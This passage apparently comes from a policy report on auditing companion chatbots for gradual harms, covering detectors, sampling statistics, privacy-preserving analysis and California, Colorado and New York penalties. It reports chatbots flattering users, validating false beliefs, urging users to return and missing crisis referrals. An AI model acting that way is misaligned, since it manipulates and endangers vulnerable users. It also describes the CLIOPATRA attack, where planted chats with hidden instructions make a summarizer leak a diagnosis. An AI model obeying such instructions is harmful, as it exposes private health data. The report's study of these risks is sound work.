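A month-long trial before release covers a few thousand volunteers at most, but the finished product may talk to millions of people for years. Only records of real use can show whether those people return more often, whether they discuss more of their lives with the chatbot, and whether its safeguards work in conversations testers didn't imagine. These records are very private. The teenager's history with the companion chatbot includes the lonely lunch, the quarrel at home and probably a lot about parents and classmates who never agreed to appear in it. An auditor therefore has to measure these patterns while reading as few messages as possible.

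### What months of use reveal

Some changes can be detected by counting messages without reading them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of adults who had opened accounts since October 2025. Six months after joining, users sent 50% more messages a day than in their first four weeks. But the count doesn't show whether a user is growing dependent or has a new job that involves more writing.

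A person or a program has to read the conversations to find out what people use a chatbot for. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 300 adults for *Bowling with ChatGPT*, covering about two years each on average. A language model labeled each turn by whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an advisor, an assistant or a companion. Between May 2024 and mid-2025, the share of participants who used it as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% to nearly 70%. Companion turns rose from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's use. The model's labels were right only 72% of the time, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

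Public collections of chats can't show such changes well. In WildChat, the source of many test conversations, nearly 95% of users have only one conversation.

### Screening replies automatically

A provider could have a large language model judge every reply, but this would be expensive, and most replies are harmless. Akpinar and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a cheaper detector that works in two stages. It checks only the chatbot's replies, and looks for eight behaviors:

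- claiming to be conscious
- claiming emotions
- claiming a body
- claiming a human past
- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user invade someone else's privacy

In the first stage, software converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A simple statistical model for each behavior then estimates from those numbers how likely the behavior is. The researchers set the cutoffs low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases in their development data. In the second stage, a language model checks only the replies that score above a cutoff, and the detector reports a behavior only if this check also finds it.

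Averaged across the eight behaviors, the detector found 76% of the true cases in replies that a person had labeled, and 86% of its reports were correct. A language model that judged every reply found 78% of them, but only 80% of its reports were correct. The first stage reduced the language model's work by 73% on these replies and by 97.1% on WildChat, where the behaviors are much rarer.

The detector's accuracy in everyday use is less certain. On conversations from the companion app Replika, about 76% of its flags were correct for the six behaviors the researchers could assess, with a wide margin of error. For WildChat, they report that the detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because the detector should flag only replies that the language model also flags.

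The researchers also ran the detector on 6,237 replies in 705 conversations from the *DelusionEval* collection. They measured how much more likely a behavior was just after it had occurred:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\Pr(\text{behavior in the next reply} \mid \text{behavior in this reply})}{\Pr(\text{behavior in any reply})}$$

The lift ranged from about 3.6 for claimed emotions to 7.3 for asking the user to stay or return. If a behavior appeared in 2% of all replies, a lift of 7.3 would mean that it appeared in 14.6% of replies straight after another instance. The researchers left out privacy violations, which were too rare to measure.

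This clustering is a good reason to count repeated detections instead of reacting to each one, but it doesn't show that one reply caused the next. Suppose a behavior appears at random in half the replies of one conversation in ten, and never in the other nine. If the conversations are equally long, the behavior's overall rate is 5%, but its rate after a reply that contains it is 50%. The lift is therefore 10, even though no reply influenced another.

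### Why a detection is not proof of harm

The same reply can affect two people differently. A language model working alone flagged 26.7% of the Replika replies for claiming a body, and 77.1% of those contained actions between asterisks, a common way of writing role-play. Some users may have believed in the body, while others were enjoying a story they had asked for. Because the detector is designed to find behavior in the chatbot's replies, it can't detect whether a user has stopped seeing friends.

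The teenager's first week with the companion shows how little a detection can reveal. Tuesday's "missed you" would probably count as a claimed emotion, the behavior the detectors identified least reliably. Saturday's invitation to come back wouldn't be flagged, because it doesn't present the visit as something the companion needs. Thursday's promise always to be there probably wouldn't be flagged either, since it offers company rather than agreement. The detector would report one behavior in a week that might be the start of a serious problem, but it might report dozens for an adult who is doing well.

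Akpinar and colleagues warn against using detections to judge individual users, and call for studies that link patterns of detections to what later happens to people. Providers could run such studies with users' consent. Anthropic already tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use and compare their answers across studies. A companion app could compare its detections with consenting adults' answers to regular questions about loneliness.

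### Most alarms about rare patterns are false

Even a detector that is usually right can be wrong in most of its alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. If a fraction $p$ of conversations has the problem, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

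Suppose 0.5% of conversations show a harmful pattern, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 100,000 conversations, it catches 450 of the 500 real cases. It also raises 4,975 false alarms among the other 99,500 conversations, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

| Real cases | Specificity | Alarms per 100,000 conversations | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
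| 0.5% | 95% | 5,425 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 99.9% | 550 | 82% |
| 0.15% | 95% | 5,128 | 3% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 235 | 57% |

A provider that warned parents or suspended accounts after every alarm in the first row would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Requiring a second check to agree would raise the share of correct alarms to about 62% if that check were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but the two checks together would miss 19% of the real cases. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

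False alarms are also a privacy problem, because somebody usually has to read the conversation to tell that an alarm was false. In the first example, reviewers would read 4,975 harmless conversations to confirm 450 real cases. The least intrusive response to a single alarm is to change the chatbot's behavior, for example by having it ask about the user's friends. This change does little harm if the alarm was false.

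### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer calculated that 0.15% was about 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. OpenAI wrote a guide that separates healthy use from concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships or obligations, and reviewed its definitions with outside experts.

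The same 1.2 million people might show these signs all year, or a new 1.2 million might show them each week, which would add up to about 62 million over a year. A regulator concerned with lasting dependence would need to know how many of the people showing signs this week also showed them last month.

OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly. In the example of 100,000 conversations, an analyst who knew that the detector's specificity was 95% could subtract the expected false alarms from the 5,425 alarms and recover the true rate of 0.5%. If the specificity were 94.6%, the same number of alarms would imply a true rate of about 0.03%. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity behind its 0.15% estimate. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's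 replies were desirable, not whether users were attached.

Anthropic's study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is more open about its method. It examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over their decisions. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and did the same for related factors such as attachment and dependency.

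| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Users active in a week, and messages | Conversations |
| Emotional attachment | 0.15% of users, 0.03% of messages | Moderate or severe in about 0.28% |
| Dependency | Included in the same category | Moderate or severe in about 0.26% |
| Published check of the detector | None in the announcement | Over 95% of ratings within one level of a person's |

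The two sets of percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because they count different things. The researchers calculated the Anthropic percentages by dividing the number of conversations they grouped under each heading (4,150 and 3,850) by the whole sample. The accuracy check is also lenient, because on a four-level scale a model that calls a moderate case mild is still within one level of a person's rating, yet this error would remove the case from the count. The first filter also missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations.

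About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. The researchers consider this a minimum because people may never return to report what happened. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. In most groups of conversations about distorted beliefs, the problem escalated as the conversation continued, whereas reliance on Claude for moral verdicts or decisions was usually steady. This is some of the best evidence that escalating validation happens in ordinary use, although a language model also made those judgments.

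Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for too short a time to study trends, so they used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps longer. Moderate and severe risks became more common in that data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who rated conversations may also have changed. Riskier conversations received more approval than average, so a provider can't rely on ratings to find them.

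### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a rule allows failures in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot meets it, an auditor would have to check about 3,000 independent, randomly sampled conversations and find no failures. This is the same calculation that gave 59 test conversations for a 5% failure rate.

Conversations from the same person are not independent, however. Someone whose first conversation encourages a delusion is more likely than a stranger to have a second one that does. If the auditor takes $m$ conversations from each user, and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the approximate number needed is

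$$n = 3{,}000 \times [1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3, this gives $3{,}000 \times 3.7 = 11{,}100$ conversations, from 1,110 people. With 100 conversations per user, the auditor would need 92,100 conversations and still need 921 people. At this correlation, the auditor always needs at least about 900 people, however many conversations each one provides. A million conversations from 200 heavy users would therefore provide much less evidence than they seemed to.

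The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure. With a detector that finds only 76% of them, the auditor would need about 3,950 independent conversations instead of 3,000.

A random sample of users can miss the people most at risk. If 1% of users are very heavy users, a sample of 3,000 people will contain about 30 of them. If the auditor finds no failures among those 30, they can conclude only that the failure rate for very heavy users is probably below 9.5%. An auditor should draw a separate sample from users above a set level of use. For a rule about change over months, each person's whole history counts as one observation, so the auditor needs thousands of people rather than thousands of chats.

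### Can summaries protect users?

Anthropic analyzes large samples of conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which a language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model summarizes each remaining group, and a final check removes any summary that contains private information. Analysts see the summaries and the number of conversations in each group, but not the messages. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

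Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledged that the system offers no formal guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit that. An attacker might know that a 45-year-old woman has asked Claude about a particular symptom, and want to learn her diagnosis. If the system discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker can submit 49 that resemble hers and contain hidden instructions to reveal the disease. Her conversation brings the group to 50, and the published summary may then reveal her diagnosis.

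On a local copy of the system with invented medical chats, the attack recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when it succeeded. Anthropic considers the attack impractical on the real service, because an attacker would not know when the company was sampling, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from a huge number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for occasional studies at secret times, but it would be weaker for a legal audit that everyone knew took place every January.

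A regulator can avoid much of this risk by asking for counts instead of written summaries. If each user can add no more than one to a total, the provider can add a little random noise to hide whether any particular person is included. The noise would hardly affect a total in the thousands. Tamkin and colleagues could not easily guarantee this kind of privacy because their system produces text.

Outside researchers have already studied conversations with Claude without seeing them. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR each wrote questions that Claude then answered about roughly 250,000 conversations. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not. Anthropic reviewed everything before release, altered or removed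 less than 5% of the categories in each study, and gave its reasons.

The pilot also showed that a question can easily produce a misleading answer when nobody can check the underlying text. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. A regulator who asked "How did the chatbot encourage dependence?" would get an alarming result even if the conversations were only about recipes. The question has to let the model answer that the chatbot did not encourage dependence.

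Each study in the pilot used its own random sample, so none could follow the same people over time. To measure gradual harms, the provider would have to calculate the change for each user before combining the results. For example, it could compare the share of the chatbot's replies to each user that showed a detected behavior in the first and sixth months, then release only the number of users for whom that share rose by more than a set amount.

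### Histories that users donate

Users can also obtain their own conversations and give them to researchers without the provider's cooperation. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their data. Karnam and colleagues paid participants $5 each for their conversations. Outside Europe, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, gathered through the product's export feature.

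Donated chat histories may be the best way to study people who use several chatbots. If the teenager talks to the companion in the evening and asks ChatGPT about the same worries at school, neither company sees the whole pattern. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used histories that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Donors can combine their own records, so the companies don't have to share a register of everyone's chatbot use. The four services' exports differ, though, so a law could usefully require a common format that includes times, model versions and stored memories.

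Donors are not a random sample. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use, and people with the most embarrassing histories may refuse to donate, or may delete parts first. The longest conversations can also be lost during analysis. In this study, some were too long for the labeling model to process, so they went unlabeled. Excess length and formatting errors together removed fewer than 250 of 138,231 conversations, but an auditor looking for slow change would particularly want the long ones.

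### Children, deletion and encryption

The published figures are least informative about minors, the people most of these laws protect. OpenAI left users under 18 out of its adoption statistics, and all of Karnam and colleagues' participants were adults. Donation also suits children poorly, because a parent would normally have to consent and might then expect to read the child's messages, including any about problems at home. Automatic counts inside the company are less intrusive, but where a law stops the chatbot from remembering a child's earlier chats, the provider would have to store those counts where the chatbot can't use them.

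Akpinar and colleagues propose checking only the chatbot's replies. This reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it, because a reply can repeat what the child said, as in "I'm sorry nobody sat with you at lunch."

Deleting messages quickly protects users, but it destroys the evidence of gradual change unless the provider keeps the scores. When a user closes their account, the provider can delete their individual scores and leave the published totals unchanged. Nobody can recheck an old score once the text is gone, so the provider would also need to keep the full conversations of a small group of consenting adults for longer.

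Anonymity can also conflict with deletion. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) said that researchers could not delete a donor's history later because they kept no record linking donors to their data. One remedy is to label each history with a random code and give that code to the donor, without storing a name beside it. The donor could then quote the code to have the history deleted.

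Ordinary encryption protects messages from outsiders, but the provider can still decrypt them. If a product makes messages readable only on the user's phone, or inside sealed hardware that the provider can't inspect, the detector has to run there too and send out only counts. Inspectors could examine the detector's code, but they couldn't read a disputed conversation unless the user shared it. That limit seems acceptable, because requiring providers to keep readable copies for inspectors would expose everyone's conversations in order to monitor a small minority.

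### What should a regulator be able to see?

Company policies are not enough to show how a provider handles chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 documents from six developers and could not determine whether some of the developers removed identifying or sensitive details from users' conversations. A regulator needs the power to ask a provider how it handles chats, and to have the provider run the regulator's own questions on a sample the regulator defines. Colorado's draft power to demand the records behind an annual report within 30 days is a start, but it covers only what the operator has chosen to measure.

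The regulator can also test the monitoring system without reading users' private messages. An inspector could use test accounts to hold 59 long conversations that contain known violations, then ask the provider which accounts the system flagged. If the system flagged all 59, the inspector could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of violations like those. Chat histories donated by users could help measure how often the system raises false alarms.

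Some disputes will still require a person to read real conversations. The inspector should read them on the provider's premises or on a secure system elsewhere, with names removed and a record kept of every file opened. Inspectors should start with the conversations of users who consent. For anyone else, the law should require a specific suspicion and a court's approval, because if a detector's alarm were enough, inspectors could read thousands of conversations in which nothing was wrong.

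## How is a violation counted, proved and punished?

Even with clear evidence of a breach, an inspector has to decide how many violations a long conversation contains. Suppose a 16-year-old exchanges 500 turns with a companion chatbot over 40 sessions and mentions suicidal thoughts in 25 messages. The chatbot never refers them to a crisis service. The 25 failures occur in 12 sessions on 10 days. California and New York require operators to have a protocol for such messages, and Colorado will from January 2027, so a penalty for this example can be calculated under all three states' laws.

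### From $20,000 to $5 billion

EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* notes that SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, contains a private right of action. An injured user can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Colorado's penalty is less certain. As the House amended it in April, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each offending output as a separate violation. The legislature's summary of the enacted law mentions neither provision, so the state's general consumer protection penalty seems to apply, and Healthier Colorado also reads the law this way. That penalty is up to $20,000 per violation, counted separately for "each consumer or transaction involved", according to the text on Counsel Stack.

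| Unit of violation | Violations in the example | SB 243, minimum in a private suit | Colorado, maximum | Colorado, maximum for 10,000 such users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 25 | $25,000 | $500,000 | $5 billion |
| Session | 12 | $12,000 | $240,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Day of use | 10 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $2 billion |
| User | 1 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $200 million |
| Product | 1 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

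Colorado's wording best supports counting violations by user. The state could try to argue that each session is a transaction, but it would have more trouble counting each reply, because the legislature seems to have dropped the clause that counted outputs. An operator would prefer to count by product, arguing that it wrote one inadequate protocol and so broke the law once. That argument is weak in Colorado because of the words "each consumer", but stronger in California because SB 243 doesn't define a violation.

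New York's penalty is up to $15,000 a day. If the state counts only the ten days on which the chatbot failed this user, the maximum is $150,000. But New York forbids operating a companion chatbot without a protocol, so the state could count every day the product was online. Ninety days online would then cost up to $1.35 million, whether the failure affected one user or 10,000.

California's newer law, SB 1119, lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 "per affected child" for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, according to the enacted text on CalMatters. The penalty grows with the number of children, but the law doesn't settle whether 25 missing referrals are one violation or 25, so a negligent operator could owe up to $5,000 or up to $125,000 for the same child. The law also doesn't define "affected", which could mean every child who received the bad replies or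 only those who suffered from them.

A legislature could count one violation per user for every 30 days that a prohibited pattern continues, which would give the provider a reason to stop it early. Counting replies doesn't work when a companion chatbot gradually replaces the other people in a teenager's life, because no single reply is a violation. Counting users works better, but the provider would pay no more for a pattern that lasts eight months than for one that lasts eight weeks.

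The totals also need some limit, since a court is unlikely to impose $5 billion for one faulty protocol. Colorado once had a cap. LegalFix's *§ 6-1-112. Civil penalties* (2018) lists a penalty of $2,000 per violation, up to $500,000 for any related series. An operator would have reached that maximum after harming 250 users, and harming more would not have raised the penalty. A cap based on a share of the company's revenue would avoid most of this problem.

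### What a transcript can prove

Proving that a chatbot harmed someone is the hardest way to establish a breach. Under SB 1119, a child or parent can sue only for actual harm from a violation of specified duties, such as the crisis protocol and the default settings. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The teenager with the companion would probably have no claim while the conversations still felt comforting, even after losing touch with every friend.

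California named SB 1119 after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and the number rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If a court accepts those figures, they are strong evidence of what the company could have known, but they don't show whether an employee ever looked at the flagged messages.

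OpenAI denies liability. In its answer to the suit, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the case was still unresolved in mid-September 2026.

Both sides rely on the same transcripts. A transcript can show that the chatbot gave a certain reply shortly before the user did something, but it can't show what the user would have done after a better reply. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the harm, so a family doesn't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. An expert could give a safer model the same conversation history to show that a better reply was possible, but how the user would have responded would still be a matter of judgment.

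The cases against Character.AI won't resolve causation either. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and those of families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided whether the conversations caused the deaths.

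Future cases may have better records. When an operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, or has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat, SB 1119 requires it to keep records that indicate self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. The operator could still delete the preceding months of ordinary conversation, in which the child may have gradually stopped mentioning anyone else. For gradual harms, the law should require the operator to keep the whole history once the duty applies.

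### Failing a test, or failing to act

A regulator can also prove a breach by showing that a product failed a specified test, without evidence that anyone was hurt. Even then, the result can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a rule allows failures in at most 5% of long conversations and an auditor runs 59 of them. As with the release test, no failures would show with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets the standard. To show with similar confidence that it breaches the standard, the auditor would need at least seven failures:

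$$\Pr(X \ge 7) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{6} \binom{59}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{59-k} \approx 0.027$$

This is the chance that a chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 5% would fail seven or more times. With one to six failures, neither side has proved its case at that level of confidence, and a chatbot right at the limit would get a result in that range about 92% of the time. Civil courts can decide on weaker evidence than statisticians usually want, but one side must still bear the uncertainty. It would be reasonable to make the provider prove compliance before release and the regulator prove a breach before imposing a penalty. For results in between, the regulator could order more tests.

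The easiest breach to prove is that a provider failed to assess, monitor or repair its product. If the law requires a risk assessment before release, the release date and the lack of an assessment are enough to prove a violation. The law also has to require providers to act on the results. The strongest case would combine proof that the provider failed in these duties with proof that the product was defective. If a provider's own test in March showed that its companion chatbot discouraged contact with friends, and the provider released the same version in April, the regulator could prove both the defect and the company's knowledge of it without relying on any child's messages.

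The consequence should depend on what is proved. Harm to a person should lead to compensation, and a failed test should lead to an order to repair the product. The largest penalties should be for providers that knew about a failure and did not fix it.

### What California will require

SB 1119 relies heavily on duties to assess risks and address them. From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits children must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarize the results of any evaluation of each harm the law covers, and describe the methods and the outside experts consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. The operator must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found.

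Eichen and Leong point out that a company that identifies and excludes minors is exempt from the duty and only has to comply with the age-check rules and publish how it does so.

The law's conduct rules require reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behavior, including encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. This partly supports Brinsa's argument that the law regulates the relationship over many turns. But the assessment provisions set no minimum conversation length, so an operator could base its assessment on three-turn tests. The covered psychological harms must also be severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", so an operator could leave out milder dependence, or harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer.

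The law requires an operator to reassess a chatbot only when it makes a substantial modification, defined as an update that materially changes functionality or performance. Brinsa suggests that making a model warmer might count. But the operator has no duty to reassess if the product stays the same while children's relationships with it deepen. A chatbot already on the market in July 2027 needs no assessment until its next substantial update. A legislature concerned with gradual harm should also require a new assessment when monitoring finds a worsening pattern.

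An existing chatbot needs its first independent audit by January 1, 2029, and a product launched after that date needs one before release. Audits are then required every two years and before any substantial modification that the operator's assessment shows would increase the risk to children. This last rule gives the operator a reason to conclude that the risk has not increased.

The auditor checks whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, including the testing behind its safeguards. This differs from testing the chatbot independently. An auditor could confirm that the operator ran every test in its policy even if none of them lasted long enough to detect dependence.

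| Document | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The operator, and the auditor where needed for the audit | Before release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Child safety policy | The public | Duty begins July 1, 2027 |
| Summary of the audit findings | The attorney general | Within 30 business days of the audit report |
| High-level summary of the audit | The public | Within 90 days of the audit report |
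| Full audit report, with permitted redactions | The attorney general, on request and for cause | Within 30 business days of the request |

The attorney general must keep the full report confidential but can use it for enforcement. Independent researchers would see only the operator's high-level summary, which is probably too little to tell whether the safeguards work in long conversations. Publishing the length of the test conversations, the failure rates and the changes since the last audit would reveal few trade secrets and no child's messages.

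### Who sets the auditor's standards, and who pays?

The enacted law contains two versions of the audit section. The second applies if a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 in September, so the second version should apply. The journalist Ramos reports that AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. That month Newsom also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent AI audits.

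The first version required the auditor to be independent of the operator and to have no financial interest in it. The operator could pay for the audit, but the payment could not depend on the result. The auditor also had to disclose conflicts of interest and certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second version omits these provisions, presumably because AB 1405 covers auditors' conduct. As of April 2025, that bill required auditors to enroll through the state's Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

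Minimum standards for auditors of every kind of AI may not cover how to test a companion chatbot. An earlier draft of SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to adopt rules by January 2028 on auditors' eligibility, independence and procedures for checking compliance, according to an analysis on GovBuddy. The enacted text leaves out this requirement, so operators and auditors will have considerable freedom to decide what counts as adequate testing.

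SB 1119 makes the operator responsible for having the audit done, so the operator will probably choose and pay the auditor. Even if the fee can't depend on the result, an auditor that wants to be hired again in two years has a reason to be lenient. The state could instead collect a fee from operators and assign auditors from the registry. It could also repeat a few of each auditor's tests and drop from the registry any auditor that regularly misses failures.

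Colorado relies more on the attorney general. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) projects no additional state spending or staff for the new law, and assumes that the attorney general's Department of Law can collect and publish operators' reports within its existing budget. Long-conversation tests are cheap to run, but the department would still need people who can design them and defend the results in court.

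### Free speech and fair notice

Children's advocates supported SB 1119, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups opposed it, according to a California Legislature analysis (2026). Companies that challenge U.S. chatbot laws are likely to rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In the Garcia case, the judge declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. If courts protect it, the weak evidence of harm becomes a serious legal problem. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation rather than causation. Much of the research on heavy chatbot use also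 shows only correlation.

Some of SB 1119's rules are therefore more open to legal challenge than others. Its rule against flattery "disproportionate to the context" depends on what the chatbot writes, so a court might treat it as a restriction on content. Limits on notifications and memory are easier to defend because they apply regardless of topic. The assessments could also be challenged. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against an earlier California law that made online companies assess whether their designs exposed children to harmful content. SB 1119 differs by focusing on harm from using the product, but an operator might still have to judge the effects of particular kinds of reply. If a court strikes down one provision, the law's severability clause is meant to preserve the rest.

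A second constitutional objection is that companies must be able to tell what a law forbids. This concern underlies the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's October 2026 complaint that Colorado's promise of enforcement discretion is not binding. Crenshaw added that the promise gives businesses "nothing concrete to plan against", that the final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect, and that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs.

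The criticism is fair, and parents could make a similar one. A later attorney general could penalize ordinary mistakes, but could also define "egregious" so narrowly that the law hardly applied. Published tests and failure limits would address much of this. The department could also let a provider correct a first violation without a penalty, as the Chamber wants, if the provider passes a new test and users keep any claim for harm already done. A provider should not get this chance for a defect it had already found and ignored.

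### Adults and small companies

Adults may object that rules written for children will restrict them too. SB 1119's rules could do this if an operator applies them to everyone instead of checking ages. Overly broad rules can also shut out the children they are meant to protect. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), for this reason, objecting in his veto message that its restrictions might amount to a ban on minors' use of the technology.

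An adult who enjoys a warm companion chatbot should be able to keep it, so a rule for adults should focus on conduct they haven't agreed to. It could require the chatbot to let them leave without pressure and to stop endorsing a delusion, and require the provider to disclose what its tests found about dependence. A regulator wouldn't have to decide how much time with a chatbot is good for an adult.

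Small providers object that an audit might cost them far more per user than it costs OpenAI or Google. SB 1119 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032, and lets any operator use one assessment for a group of comparable chatbots. The exemption is generous, since a small app devoted entirely to companionship could go unaudited for years. Revenue should affect what a company pays for a test more than whether its product is tested, so a regulator could run a standard set of long test conversations itself and charge small companies little or nothing.

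### Repairing a relationship already under way

When a harm is still developing, an order to change the product is usually more useful than a fine. A fine imposed three years later doesn't help a child who still confides only in the chatbot, and it may not compensate the child either. California's penalties go to the office of the prosecutor who brought the case or, if the attorney general brought it, to a state enforcement fund.

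Both states allow injunctions. Under SB 1119, the attorney general and families who sue can seek one, but other public prosecutors can't. In Colorado, the attorney general and district attorneys share public enforcement, including injunctions, as the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Chapter 29* explains. The Colorado court that issues an order keeps control of the case and can impose up to $10,000 for each violation of the order. This suits a repair that has to last, because the regulator can return to the same court if the problem comes back.

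An order to correct a violation should specify the failed test, the result the provider has to reach and the deadline. An order to "stop fostering dependence" would be as vague as the original rule. If a companion chatbot had answered 20 mentions of loneliness without suggesting contact with anyone, the order could require such suggestions in a set share of similar test conversations. It should also require the provider to show that the new version isn't cold toward grieving or frightened users.

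The repair has to work for existing users, whose histories still contain the old replies and whose stored memories may repeat them. A new test account has neither, so it could pass while a teenager's existing companion chatbot behaved as before. An auditor should retest the product with long histories, including some from consenting users. The provider might need to remove or rewrite stored memories that the faulty version created. The auditor should repeat the test about three months later and again after the next model update, because the old behavior could return over time or with the update.

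Providers should also notify the people affected. Someone whose chatbot endorsed a false belief for months has particular reason to know that the provider has found a fault in it. The notice should describe the fault, the period and the change, and explain how to download the conversations and reach a person for help. A notice to a child's parents should describe what the product did wrong without revealing what the child confided. Providers can identify recipients from their detection records. Because false alarms are common, they should tell users that the fault may have affected their conversations, not that they are dependent or deluded.

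Sudden changes to a chatbot can also harm users. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions in 2023, many users described the change as a loss or bereavement. An order should allow time to warn users and make changes gradually, unless there is immediate danger, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. If the provider repeatedly fails the new tests, the court could stop it from accepting new users who are minors and require a plan for existing ones before any shutdown.
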